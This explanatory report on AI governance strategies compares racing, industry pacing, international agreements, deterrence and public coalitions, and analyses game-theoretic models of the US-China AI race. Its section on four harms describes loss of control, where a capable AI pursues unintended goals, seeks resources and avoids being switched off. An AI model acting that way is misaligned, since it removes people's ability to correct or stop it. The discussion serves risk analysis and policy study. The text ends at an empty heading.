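# Racing, Pacing or Agreement: Strategies for Reducing Catastrophic AI Risk

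## What the strategies are and what they are meant to prevent

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled humans. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind openly aim to build it. In May 2023, the heads of all three companies signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority, as Amadori, Behrens and colleagues recount in *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*. People who take this warning seriously recommend opposite strategies, each based on an argument about cause and effect. Some want the United States to build advanced AI before anyone else does, and others want to forbid everyone from building it.

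Superintelligence is an AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. Compute is the chips and computing capacity that developers use to train and run AI models. Governments find compute the easiest ingredient of AI to count and withhold, because the most advanced models need thousands of specialised chips. An intelligence explosion is a rapid acceleration of AI progress that begins when AI does AI research. Better systems do the research faster, the research produces still better systems, and human researchers no longer set the pace. A shortage of chips or electricity could slow this loop, although some experts whom Amadori and colleagues survey expect AI to ease those shortages too, for instance by designing more efficient chips.

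Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue the aims its developers and users intend. Developers train a system rather than programming its aims directly, so it may learn aims they did not intend. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) distinguish two ways this can happen. Developers may specify the wrong goal, or they may specify the right goal but the system learns a different one.

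### The parts of a theory of change

A theory of change is a chain of claims about how an action leads to an outcome, here a lower risk of catastrophe. The term comes from the evaluation of public programmes. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Theory-Based Approaches to Evaluation*, a guide for federal evaluators, separates the sequence of expected results from the explanation of why each result should lead to the next. The explanation includes the mechanism behind each link, the assumptions (conditions that must hold for the link to work) and the outside influences that could break it. The Center for Theory of Change, in *TOC Background*, also asks planners to state their assumptions in a form that they can test.

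Testing matters more here than in most public programmes because the arrival of superintelligence can't be repeated. Evaluators of an anti-smoking campaign can wait a few years and count the smokers, but most of the checking of these strategies has to happen in advance, by examining each step that is supposed to lead from the strategy to lower risk.

A proposal from Washington shows the parts. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, reports hearing it from several people there: the United States should tighten its export controls, so that it is further ahead of China and can more comfortably slow down. (Qian studies Chinese AI at GovAI, a research institute.)

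| Part | In the example |
|---|---|
| Actor | The US government |
| Action | It tightens export controls on advanced chips |
| Intermediate effect | Chinese developers fall further behind, and American companies can slow down without losing first place |
| Reduced risk | Loss of control, because safety work gets time to keep up |
| Assumptions | Chips are what holds Chinese developers back; American companies spend the extra time on safety; Washington can tell when the lead is large enough |

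The last assumption looks weakest. When Qian asked how far ahead was far enough, nobody had a clear answer, and Qian thinks current policies imply that a larger lead is always better. If so, the time to slow down never comes, and the strategy produces a bigger lead without reducing risk. Export controls may still be worth having for other reasons, such as keeping advanced AI out of a rival's armed forces, but that is a different theory of change and needs separate evidence.

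Convergence Analysis, a research group, sets a higher standard. It asks for a "theory of victory", a military term it uses to mean a safe end state together with a plausible plan for reaching it. A plan to persuade every company to stop voluntarily fails this test because it is implausible, as does hoping for an unforeseen technical barrier, because that gives nobody anything to do. Proposals that mainly provide more time have difficulty meeting the requirement for an end state. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) argues for a worldwide halt to frontier AI development, and lists "not a complete strategy" among the halt's drawbacks. Barnett and Scher belong to the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence.

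### Four harms, and why they do not move together

Catastrophic risk means the chance of harm on the scale of mass death, permanent loss of human control or lasting tyranny. Barnett and Scher identify four such harms, and most of the strategies aim to prevent one or two of them.

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that pursue unintended aims. A sufficiently capable system would achieve a wide range of goals more easily if it had more resources and nobody could switch it off, so even a system without malice could come into conflict with people because of a harmless-looking error in its goals.

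In misuse, the AI does what its user wants, and the user is responsible for the harm. The standard example is a terrorist group that uses AI to help it build a biological weapon. Barnett and Scher also count catastrophes that people cause through carelessness. The risk grows as more people get access to powerful models, whether through open release or theft.

War between great powers could break out before anyone builds a superintelligence. A nuclear-armed state that expects its rival's AI project to neutralise its deterrent has a reason to attack the rival's data centres while it still can. Katzke and Futerman consider such an attack rational for a state that puts its own survival first, and they point out that the attacker might believe it could keep a cyberattack or conventional strike from escalating.

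The remaining harm is concentration of power, in which a small group gains power and nobody can remove it. Barnett and Scher have in mind a stable, global authoritarian regime, while advocates of an American lead are usually thinking of China. Katzke and Futerman add that the danger also exists inside the winning country, because the few people who command a superintelligence would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as their country has over its rivals, making a coup far easier.

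A strategy can lower the risk of one of these harms and raise the risk of another. Barnett and Scher compare today's lightly regulated industry with an American national project, in which the US government races to superintelligence and takes control of AI development worldwide. They rate the risk of misuse as high in the lightly regulated world and low under the national project, which could centralise safeguards and limit who gets the technology. But they rate the risks of war and authoritarian lock-in as medium in the lightly regulated world and high under the national project, and the risk of losing control as high in both. These ratings are judgements by two opponents of the national project, not measurements. The direction of the trade-off is plausible even if its size is in doubt, because the secrecy and central command that keep a model away from terrorists also frighten rival states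 and empower whoever is in command. Barnett and Scher prefer a halt, but they give it a medium risk of lock-in and concede that the machinery for shutting down AI projects everywhere could serve authoritarian ends.

### Two races

Racing means developing AI as fast as possible to get or stay ahead of a rival. AI companies race each other for customers and capital. *Anthropic debuts updated Claude Fable and Mythos models* (Forlini, 2026) describes a price war between them as Anthropic prepares to go public. The United States and China race each other for security and influence. The difference between these races matters for any plan to slow down, because a government can impose one rule on all the companies in its territory, but no authority can impose one on both countries.

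In late 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google lead the commercial AI race, and which one is ahead depends on the week and the measure. PYMNTS reported in *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon in November, scoring 65 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of capability tests. OpenAI then released GPT-6.2 Astra. Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that Fable kept its lead on the index only at its maximum setting and otherwise tied with its competitors at 62. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked Astra first on their own benchmark in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*.

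The United States leads China in AI. According to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI capabilities, every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, puts the lag at up to nine months. The gap is smaller on some measures. Caixin Global (2026) reported in April that Stanford's AI Index had found a difference of 2.7 per cent between the two countries' best models.

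People often cite the race with China when arguing about the commercial race. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI czar, put the American lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts" (quoted by 80,000 Hours in *China's AI runs on American chips*). Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic and so an interested party, wants the industry to slow down, but in a passage that Qian quotes he says the slowdown should be no longer than the lead over China. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026) reports that American companies invoked Chinese competition as they sped ahead, until a series of incidents of unpredictable AI behaviour led Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI to back some form of slowdown. Neither the Trump administration nor Beijing seemed inclined to follow.

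The objection about China is stronger against some proposals than others. If one American company stops alone, its customers mostly move to American competitors and the national lead hardly changes, but if all of them stop, the lead shrinks every month unless China stops too. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) counts dozens of strong developers competing commercially in China, compared with three American frontier companies, so any agreement with Beijing would have to hold for many firms.

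### Five families of strategy and four quantities

The strategies fall into five groups. The first is to win the race and use the lead to prevent a catastrophe. The second is to rely on careful companies and on pacing across the industry, which means slowing capability progress so that safety work can keep up. The third is to negotiate agreements between states to slow or halt development. The fourth is to deter attempts to rush to superintelligence by threatening to sabotage them. The fifth is to build a broad public coalition that pushes companies and governments to act.

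Many people support more than one of these strategies, and some combinations work better than others. Convergence Analysis says public awareness of AI risk could help several strategies at once. But trying to win the race conflicts with deterrence by sabotage. A country that wants to win needs security tight enough to keep out foreign spies, while Barnett and Scher observe that deterrence by sabotage works only if rival states can see into each other's projects and damage them.

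The choice between the families depends largely on how hard alignment is, how soon AGI comes, how large the winner's advantage is, and how feasible coordination is. The winner's advantage is how much better it is to come first than second, assuming no catastrophe.

A calculation by Katzke and Futerman shows how the decision to build superintelligence can depend on such quantities. In their example, the United States is on the verge of building one and estimates a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it estimates a 20 per cent chance that China will build one instead, which it regards as equally bad because China would either lose control or gain military dominance. A government that cares above all about its own survival would therefore build. If alignment is harder than the government thought and the chance of losing control is 30 per cent, it would hold back by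 the same reasoning. It would also hold back if an agreement cut the chance of a Chinese superintelligence to 5 per cent, even if the chance of losing control stayed at 10 per cent. The calculation assumes that coming second is as bad as losing control, which presupposes an enormous winner's advantage. It also assumes that the government must decide now. If it had ten years, it could first try to change the other probabilities.

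Experts disagree widely about these inputs. Amadori and colleagues, who work at the campaign group ControlAI and the AI company Conjecture, reproduce a list of personal estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction. Yann LeCun, who won a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, puts it at 0 per cent; Geoffrey Hinton, who won the same award, puts it at 50; and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the subject, puts it above 95. Amodei's estimate of 10 to 25 per cent includes deliberate misuse. The figures are informal and come from different years, so they are better evidence of how much experts disagree than of how large the risk is.

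Much of that disagreement concerns alignment. Amadori and colleagues find that people who expect the first superintelligence to dominate the world and people who expect it to end humanity largely agree about how fast and how far AI will develop, but disagree about whether developers will learn to control such a system in time. A third group expects AI to take over much human work without overturning the economy or the balance of power. This group expects the winner's advantage to be modest and the race to be more like ordinary competition between industries.

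How well each strategy can work depends on how soon superintelligence arrives. Some of the forecasts that Amadori and colleagues cite place it as early as 2026 to 2029, while Barnett and Scher think that reliable alignment may take decades of research. If both are right, even a diligent racing project would not solve alignment in time. Short timelines also weaken strategies that depend on treaties or public movements, which usually take years to build.

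The size of the winner's advantage depends heavily on whether an intelligence explosion occurs. If one does, a lead of a few months might grow into a decisive strategic advantage, which is enough superiority to dominate all rivals. Otherwise, followers have time to catch up. Katzke and Futerman conclude that the sudden leap in capability that would make first place so valuable would also leave the least time to develop methods of control, so it strengthens the case for caution as well as the case for hurrying.

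Coordination is the quantity that governments can influence most directly. Katzke and Futerman judge an agreement between the United States and China to be achievable, provided that it includes verification, a way for each party to check that the other is complying. Barnett and Scher, who strongly favor such an agreement, wrote in 2025 that the political will for a halt was missing. Better inspection can make cheating harder to hide, but it cannot give two rivals a reason to agree. They have a reason only if some outcome leaves both of them better off than the race does, and no such outcome exists in a contest where one side's gain is always the other's equal loss.

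## Zero-sum, positive-sum and mixed competition

Game theorists call a two-player contest zero-sum if the players' payoffs add up to the same total in every outcome. One player's gain is then the other's equal loss, so if one prefers outcome X to outcome Y, the other prefers Y to X. In a positive-sum interaction, at least one outcome leaves both players better off than some other outcome does. Most real contests are mixed-motive, meaning the players' interests clash over some outcomes and coincide over others. A buyer and a seller want different prices, but both would rather settle on one than lose the sale.

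Whether competition over AI is zero-sum depends partly on what the competitors want from it. Health and wealth are absolute goods, which people can enjoy however much others have. If Chinese scientists used AI to discover a cancer drug, it would also work for patients in Chicago. Military superiority and status are positional goods, because having them means having more than somebody else. The more a government wants AI for positional reasons, the closer its contest with a rival comes to zero-sum. But even a purely military rivalry has costs that both sides would like to avoid, since doubling both arsenals would leave both sides poorer without changing their relative strength.

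The AI competition can't be strictly zero-sum if it could end in a shared catastrophe. This holds even if two governments want only supremacy and regard defeat as no better than extinction. If victory is worth 1 and defeat and extinction are each worth 0, the payoffs add up to 1 when either side wins and 0 when AI destroys both, so the total isn't constant. Both governments would also prefer a coin toss for supremacy to certain extinction, a shared preference that is impossible in a zero-sum game. The argument requires only that the catastrophe would hit both sides. *The Selfish Moratorium*, from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, contrasts superintelligence with missiles and nuclear warheads because an AI that escapes control also endangers the country that built it, while a warhead mainly harms the enemy.

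### Four games

A shared interest in avoiding catastrophe doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on it. That depends on how each side ranks four outcomes. Suppose that each side either races or pauses, and that its payoff is

- R if both pause,
- T if it races while its rival pauses,
- P if both race,
- S if it pauses while its rival races.

The ranking determines which outcomes are stable, in the sense that neither side can do better by changing only its own choice. (Game theorists call such an outcome a Nash equilibrium.)

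| Game | Ranking | Best reply if the rival pauses | Best reply if the rival races | Stable outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | T > R > P > S | Race | Race | Both race |
| Trust dilemma | R > T > P > S | Pause | Race | Both pause, or both race |
| Chicken | T > R > S > P | Race | Pause | One races and the other pauses |
| Harmony | R > T > S > P | Pause | Pause | Both pause |

The 2026 essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* shows that nuclear weapons can produce two of these games. Suppose building a bomb costs 1 and a country with a bomb can take 2 from a country without one. If neither builds, both get 0, and if both build, both get −1. If only one builds, it gets 1 and the other gets −2. Building is better whatever the rival does, so both build and end up poorer, which is a prisoner's dilemma.

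Once both countries have bombs, deciding whether to use them is a trust dilemma. In the essay's example, each side gets 0 from peace. If only one side strikes first, it loses 2 because the victim retaliates, and the victim loses 5. If both attack, each loses 4. Neither side wants to strike a peaceful rival, but a side that expects an attack would still rather strike, because it can destroy some of the weapons aimed at it.

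Chicken takes its name from two drivers who speed towards each other. Each wants the other to swerve, but a driver who is sure the other won't does better to swerve. In harmony, pausing is best whatever the rival does, so nobody needs persuading.

### A worked example

The following numbers are an illustration, not a forecast. Two equal rivals compete to build superintelligence. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, on a scale from 0 (second place is as good as first) to 1 (the loser gets nothing). A catastrophe gives both sides −C. A winner that raced causes a catastrophe 15 per cent of the time, and a winner that paused to work on safety never does. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. A lone racer wins 90 per cent of the time. The four payoffs are then

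- R = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (1 − W) = 1 − 0.5W
- T = 0.9 × (0.85 − 0.15C) + 0.1 × (1 − W) = 0.865 − 0.1W − 0.135C
- P = 0.5 × (0.85 − 0.15C) + 0.5 × [0.85(1 − W) − 0.15C] = 0.85 − 0.425W − 0.15C
- S = 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × [0.85(1 − W) − 0.15C] = 0.865 − 0.765W − 0.135C

If a rival pauses, racing is the better reply when T > R, which simplifies to C < 0.4W/0.135 − 1. If the rival races, racing is the better reply when P > S, which simplifies to C < 0.34W/0.015 − 1.

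If the winner takes everything (W = 1), the game is a prisoner's dilemma when C is below about 2, a trust dilemma when C is between about 2 and 22, and harmony when C is higher. If the winner's advantage is only 0.4, these thresholds fall to about 0.2 and 8. The table shows one example of each game with W = 1.

| C | Both pause (R) | Race alone (T) | Both race (P) | Pause alone (S) | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
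| 1 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.28 | −0.04 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.09 | −0.33 | −0.58 | Trust dilemma |
| 30 | 0.50 | −3.29 | −4.08 | −3.95 | Harmony |

The trust dilemma covers such a wide range because a second racer adds little danger. The chance of catastrophe is 13.5 per cent when one side races and 15 per cent when both do. The second side also regains an even chance of winning by racing.

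Within the trust dilemma, the worse the catastrophe (the higher C is), the less each side needs to trust its rival before pausing. At C = 3, a side should pause only if it thinks its rival is at least 67 per cent likely to pause too. This threshold falls to 38 per cent at C = 5 and 5 per cent at C = 15.

One of two important assumptions is that a pause removes the risk completely. If a winner that paused still caused a catastrophe 10 per cent of the time, the prisoner's dilemma would extend up to C = 7 instead of 2 (with W = 1), because a pause would reduce the risk by much less. To argue that a high risk favours restraint, pessimists about alignment therefore have to show that the extra time would reduce that risk.

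The other assumption is that two racers are hardly more dangerous than one. Suppose instead that a race between two sides ends in catastrophe 40 per cent of the time, perhaps because it leads to war. The game then becomes chicken for values of C between about 0.8 and 2. Each side would want to be the only racer, and could try to make the other stop by convincing it that it will never stop itself.

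### Which game the published models describe

The example simplifies a model from *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a May 2026 preprint that has not been peer reviewed. The preprint uses the same W and C, the same choice between racing and pausing, and the same 15 per cent risk, but adds two variables. The capability gap is the leader's advantage over the laggard. Technological uncertainty is doubt about whether superintelligence is possible and what it would take to build it, and it makes the result of a race harder to predict. In the preprint, a pause is a delay after which one side still wins, but safely.

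For equal rivals, their formulas give the following limits.

| Winner's advantage | Uncertainty | Chance that a lone racer wins | Both race if C is below | Both pause if C is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Low (0.1) | 82% | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 1 | Moderate (0.2) | 68% | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.7 | Low (0.1) | 82% | 0.8 | 5.9 |

Between the two limits, either result is stable. A smaller prize makes a pause easier to sustain. More uncertainty also helps, because cutting corners on safety then improves a racer's chances less.

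Roussel and colleagues divide the possibilities into four "worlds". In Safe Harmony, both sides pause. In Preemption, which includes the prisoner's dilemma and is most common when the rivals are nearly level, both race. Trust is the trust dilemma. In Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard races, which can happen because a large lead makes the leader more careful and the laggard more reckless. Suppose the leader has an 88 per cent chance of winning if both sides make the same choice, uncertainty is low and W is 1. By racing while the leader pauses, the laggard raises its own chance from 12 to 38 per cent. When C is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the laggard chooses to race and the leader still prefers to pause.

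Roussel and colleagues get their 15 per cent from surveys of AI researchers. In one collection covering more than 2,700 researchers, between 38 and 51 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome. The researchers were judging the future as a whole, whereas the model applies the figure to a winner that has raced, so the surveys support the figure's general size better than its use in the model.

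C is even harder to measure, and governments act on the cost they perceive. Roussel and colleagues argue that this perceived cost is rising. They cite a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, which over 30,000 people signed, a poll in which 61 per cent of Americans said AI poses risks to humanity, and the declaration on AI risk that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park later that year. Most of this evidence dates from 2023 and 2024, and public concern doesn't show that governments are concerned. Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, which presents the same research for general readers, concedes that current investment suggests the major powers still expect to benefit from racing. Two of the seven researchers also work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, so they have an interest in the conclusion.

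Katzke and Futerman argue that C must be high for anyone who has a good reason to race. Racers assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and put their survival first. On those assumptions, a machine that can defeat every army would be a mortal danger to its own country if it escaped control, and the project to build it would risk a pre-emptive attack. A government could avoid an attack in three ways, but Katzke and Futerman find fault with each. Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence would mean, but then they aren't racing to build it and there is no need to hurry. The government might keep its project secret, but the data centres and electricity it needs make it unlikely to stay secret. The rivals might hold back because they expect to win themselves, but then the race must be so close that nobody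 has time for safety.

*Most Technologies Aren't Races* makes a similar objection, that it is inconsistent to dismiss alignment on the grounds that AI is an ordinary technology and then say that working on alignment would cause an intolerable delay in an all-important race.

Katzke and Futerman illustrate their trust dilemma with a payoff of 10 for each side if both hold back and 1 each if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these numbers, a government should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will do the same. The numbers are invented, but they show why Katzke and Futerman think imperfect verification could be good enough. They also show how distrust alone can start a race, as in the earlier calculation, where fear of a Chinese superintelligence leads the United States to build its own.

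Much of the argument depends on their premise about survival. A government that also wants dominance for its own sake could rank a risky victory above mutual restraint, which would turn the game back into a prisoner's dilemma. A government that feared its rival would secretly restart years later could do the same, because it would value mutual restraint at less than 10.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* answers two people who think that fear of the rival is reason enough to race. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues that any arms-control agreement would collapse because breaking out of it would be too easy and too tempting. Hunter Ash, a commentator, adds that AI has no equivalent of nuclear retaliation. A country can keep a nuclear bomb in reserve, but he thinks that building a superintelligence means using it, so a country that held back from building one could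 not retaliate. He concludes that restraint makes sense only if the risk of catastrophe is well above 50 per cent.

In the essay's model, a lone builder always wins unless it loses control, and nothing changes if nobody builds. If p is the chance that the winner loses control, G the gain from winning and D the loss in a catastrophe, building alone is worth (1 − p)G − pD, compared with 0 for mutual restraint. The game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a trust dilemma once p rises above G/(G + D). If catastrophe is exactly as bad as winning is good, this threshold is 50 per cent, as Ash says. It falls to 10 per cent if catastrophe is nine times as bad, and to 1 per cent if it's 99 times as bad.

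This condition is almost the same as the one in the worked example. If payoffs are measured relative to what each side gets when both pause, the limit in that example is a catastrophe about five times as bad as a safe win is good, whatever the value of W. The essay's formula gives a limit of 5.7 times for the same 15 per cent risk.

The essay's formula doesn't include how bad it would be to lose the race, so Ash's fear can't turn a trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma. It does raise the amount of trust both sides need. If p is 15 per cent and catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, each side must be 63 per cent confident in the other when losing is as bad as winning is good, and 72 per cent confident when losing is twice as bad.

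Readers of the essay questioned the values it assigned to winning and losing. One pointed out that rapid progress could save a leader from dying of old age, which would make winning far more attractive to the person who decides. The same reader thought that most winners would treat the losers tolerably. If so, and if the risk of catastrophe is very low, both sides may prefer a race to a pause. Game theorists call this deadlock, and neither side would then gain from an agreement to stop. People who want to accelerate AI and people who want to halt it disagree partly about whether AI competition is really a deadlock.

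*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), from the American research organisation RAND, offers a third model, which compares the benefit of racing with a shared loss that both countries suffer as soon as either accelerates. Suppose that AGI is worth 100 to the country that builds it first and 50 to the other, and that accelerating alone raises a country's chance of being first from 50 to 90 per cent. The benefit of accelerating is then 40 per cent of the difference between the two values, or 20. If the expected shared loss is below 20, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, and if it's higher, they are in a trust dilemma. Harmony never arises, because once one country accelerates, the other suffers the full loss anyway and does better if it accelerates too.

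This last point doesn't show that racing is always right, though people often read it that way. Grace (2026) argues in *AI as a Trojan horse race* that going fast isn't clearly good even for a selfish competitor. A commenter replied that staying out doesn't help, because a rival's misaligned AI would ruin everyone and a rival's aligned AI would mean defeat. That is a good reason to race against someone who is already racing, but it doesn't address how to treat a rival that would stop if it could be sure you would too.

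A prisoner's dilemma differs from a trust dilemma in the same way in all three models, but none of them measures which one the United States and China are in. Abraham and colleagues stress that this depends on the countries' shared perception of what they stand to gain and lose. If leaders believe the prize exceeds the risk, they will race even if they are wrong.

### The case for sharing a much larger pie

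The comparison depends on the size of the prize as well as on C. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, argues that AI could make the prize so large that fighting over shares would be foolish. He first set out the idea in a 2018 talk, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (Drexler, 2018), and developed it in a 2024 essay of the same name. "Paretotopian" combines "utopia" with the name of the economist Vilfredo Pareto. A change is a Pareto improvement if it makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off, and a Paretotopian future would make almost everyone better off.

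Dividing a fixed stock of resources is zero-sum. But people usually value an extra dollar less the more they have, and economists often represent this with a logarithm, so that each doubling of wealth adds the same satisfaction. In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Drexler compares a 50 per cent increase in total resources with a thousandfold increase, and an equal split with a 90 per cent share for one side. The gains, counted in doublings from an equal start, are as follows.

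| Growth in total resources | Equal split | 90% share | 10% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 0.6 | 1.4 | −1.7 |
| Thousandfold | 10.0 | 10.8 | 7.6 |

A side that gets only 10 per cent ends up much poorer than it started after modest growth, but 200 times richer after a thousandfold expansion. The incentive to grab 90 per cent falls from more than half of a successful grabber's total gain to less than a tenth.

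In absolute terms, the extra gain from grabbing is 0.8 doublings in both rows, because a logarithm counts every doubling equally. Drexler accepts that the formula implies this, but thinks most people would work harder to go from $100,000 a year to $200,000 than from $100 million to $200 million. His argument also works without that claim, as long as grabbing might fail. If a failed attempt leaves the grabber with no gain at all, the attempt is worthwhile at any risk of failure up to 59 per cent with 50 per cent growth, but only up to 8 per cent with thousandfold growth.

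The argument depends on leaders foreseeing the expansion and treating it as a single decision. At the 3.5 per cent annual growth that Drexler takes as typical of the world economy, a thousandfold increase takes about 200 years, which is longer than any politician plans for. In 2018 he said that serious policy discussion would not consider such prospects, and his strategy was to have agreements ready for when events changed that.

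### Relative gains, rank and promises

Scholars of international relations have a standard objection to arguments of this kind. States have no higher authority to protect them, so they care about their gains relative to their rivals' as well as their absolute gains. A rival that gains more from a deal that benefits both may later use that advantage to dominate them.

In the worked example, suppose that each side cares about relative gains and subtracts half of its rival's payoff from its own. With W = 1, the prisoner's dilemma then extends to values of C up to about 7 instead of 2. If each side subtracts 80 per cent, the limit is about 22. Concern for relative gains also weakens Drexler's argument. A side that subtracts half of its rival's doublings from its own would try to grab 90 per cent of a thousandfold expansion at any risk of failure up to 29 per cent, compared with 8 per cent if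 it counted only its own doublings.

The objection would be decisive only if states cared only about relative gains. Such a state would be indifferent between peaceful equality and the extinction of both sides, because neither puts it ahead. No government behaves like that, and the theory that states worry about relative gains because they want to survive gives them no reason to be indifferent to extinction. A government can deeply distrust its rival and still prefer restraint if it thinks the catastrophe would be bad enough.

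Positional goods are a harder problem for Drexler, because abundance can't make everyone rank first. He thinks differences in rank could survive while everyone became richer, with billionaires building starships and the global poor having orbital spacecraft. But he concedes in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* that the value people place on power over others remains a problem. In his 2025 essay *Coercive Cooperation*, he gives each side a payoff of 95 for mutual cooperation, while successful domination gives the winner 100 and the loser −100. He admits that the small five-point difference may undervalue things like crushing an enemy or recovering sacred territory.

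Even with the payoffs as he states them, a side that was certain of its rival's cooperation would gain 5 by seeking domination. If an all-out arms race is worth about 0 on average, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. But cooperation has the higher expected payoff if the rival has more than a 5 per cent chance of noticing the attempt in time and starting an arms race in response.

On military superiority, Drexler argues that AI could make defence so strong that one country's wealth would no longer threaten another. He draws on the political scientist Robert Jervis, who argued in 1978 that rivalry is mildest when defence is easier than attack and each side can tell the other's defensive weapons from offensive ones. Drexler expects AI to design better defences and better ways of inspecting them. *Gradual paths to collective flourishing* discusses the main difficulty, that a defensive build-up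 has historically looked much like an offensive one. Better verification might help countries tell the two apart. This part of Drexler's case is a prediction about technology that nobody has built yet, and a government that doubts the prediction has reason to keep competing for superiority.

Another objection is that a promise to share the benefits may be unenforceable. If two countries agree that whichever builds superintelligence first will share the benefits, the winner may by then be too strong for anyone to hold it to the agreement, and the loser knows this in advance. After a thousandfold expansion, the winner could share while giving up little, but it still wouldn't have to. Katzke and Futerman accept that no realistic commitment can change the payoffs when a state believes its survival is at stake.

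A promise to hold back is easier to keep than a promise to share later, because both sides remain strong enough to resume if the other cheats. In a trust dilemma, neither side wants to cheat as long as it believes the other is complying, so they need reassurance more than punishment. Drexler proposes moving to stronger defences in small steps, so that neither side has to rely on the other's goodwill for long. He also proposes pressing a reluctant rival with warnings rather than threats. The rival may not believe a threat, because carrying it out would harm the country making it. In a warning, a country describes what it would do anyway in its own interest, such as building up its forces if the rival refuses mutual security. The rival has reason to take the warning seriously only while the country giving it could still catch up.

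## Models of how a race develops over time

In the two-by-two games in the previous section, including the one Roussel and colleagues use, each side decides once, without seeing what the other does. Real rivals watch each other for years and can speed up, slow down, pause and restart, so what each does today depends on how it expects the other to respond. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, point out that a one-shot model can't show whether fear of a renewed race would hold two rivals to an agreement.

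Stafford and Trager's draft model shows why timing matters. If the leader in a technology race offers the laggard regular payments to stay out, the offer fails because the laggard knows that a leader far enough ahead could stop paying. A promise to share the benefits of superintelligence fails for the same reason. A single large payment fails too, since the laggard can take the money and keep racing. Sharing technology can work because it keeps the laggard advanced enough to rejoin the race if the leader breaks its word. They compare this with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which offers countries help with civilian nuclear power if they give up nuclear weapons. About 40 countries could build such weapons and nine have, though alliances with nuclear powers also helped keep the number low.

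### Skill, recklessness and knowledge of rivals

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a model that many later ones extend. Its teams also choose only once, but they choose how careful to be rather than simply whether to race.

1. Chance gives each team a level of capability between 0 and µ.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
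3. A team's score is its capability minus its safety. The team with the highest score builds the AI.
4. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI succeeds. Otherwise there is a disaster.
5. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely.

The variable e measures enmity, from 0, where a team doesn't care who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The larger µ is, the more skill matters. Abandoning all precautions adds 1 to a team's score, which rarely changes the winner if µ is 10. If µ is close to 0, the least cautious team wins, so all teams abandon precautions.

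In the simplest case, all the teams know each other's capabilities. Suppose that e is 1 and the leader is 0.3 ahead of the next team. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.8, the next team could win by choosing just under 0.5, and it would rather take a risk of about 50 per cent than let its rival succeed. The leader therefore has to lower its safety level to 0.3, where no team gains by overtaking it, and the chance of disaster is 70 per cent. If e were 0.5, the leader could choose a safety level of 0.6 without giving any team a reason to overtake it.

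Armstrong and colleagues derive formulas for this case, for the case where teams know only their own capability, and for the case where they don't know even that. With µ = 2, the formulas give the following chances of disaster.

| Teams | Enmity | Teams know nothing | Teams know only their own capability | Teams know everyone's capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
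| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Lower enmity always reduces the risk. Adding teams usually increases it, but not when capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own. In that case only weak teams take risks, and adding teams makes a weak team less likely to win. With the importance of capability (µ) at 5 and enmity (e) at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 per cent to about 1 per cent.

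Surprisingly, knowledge of capabilities tends to increase the danger. A team that knows only its own capability is reckless only if it is weak, so a reckless team wins only when all the teams are weak. When capabilities are public, the leader takes risks whenever another team is close behind, which happens far more often. Making capabilities public is safer, however, when µ and e are both low. With two teams and both values at 0.5, the risk is 67 per cent when capabilities are public and 78 per cent when each team knows only its own.

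Complete ignorance is the safest condition, and in 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought it was close to the real situation, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work. It describes 2026 less well, since companies can compare their models on public rankings. Armstrong and colleagues also warned that secrecy can prevent rivals from building the trust they need for an agreement.

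### How luck changes the result

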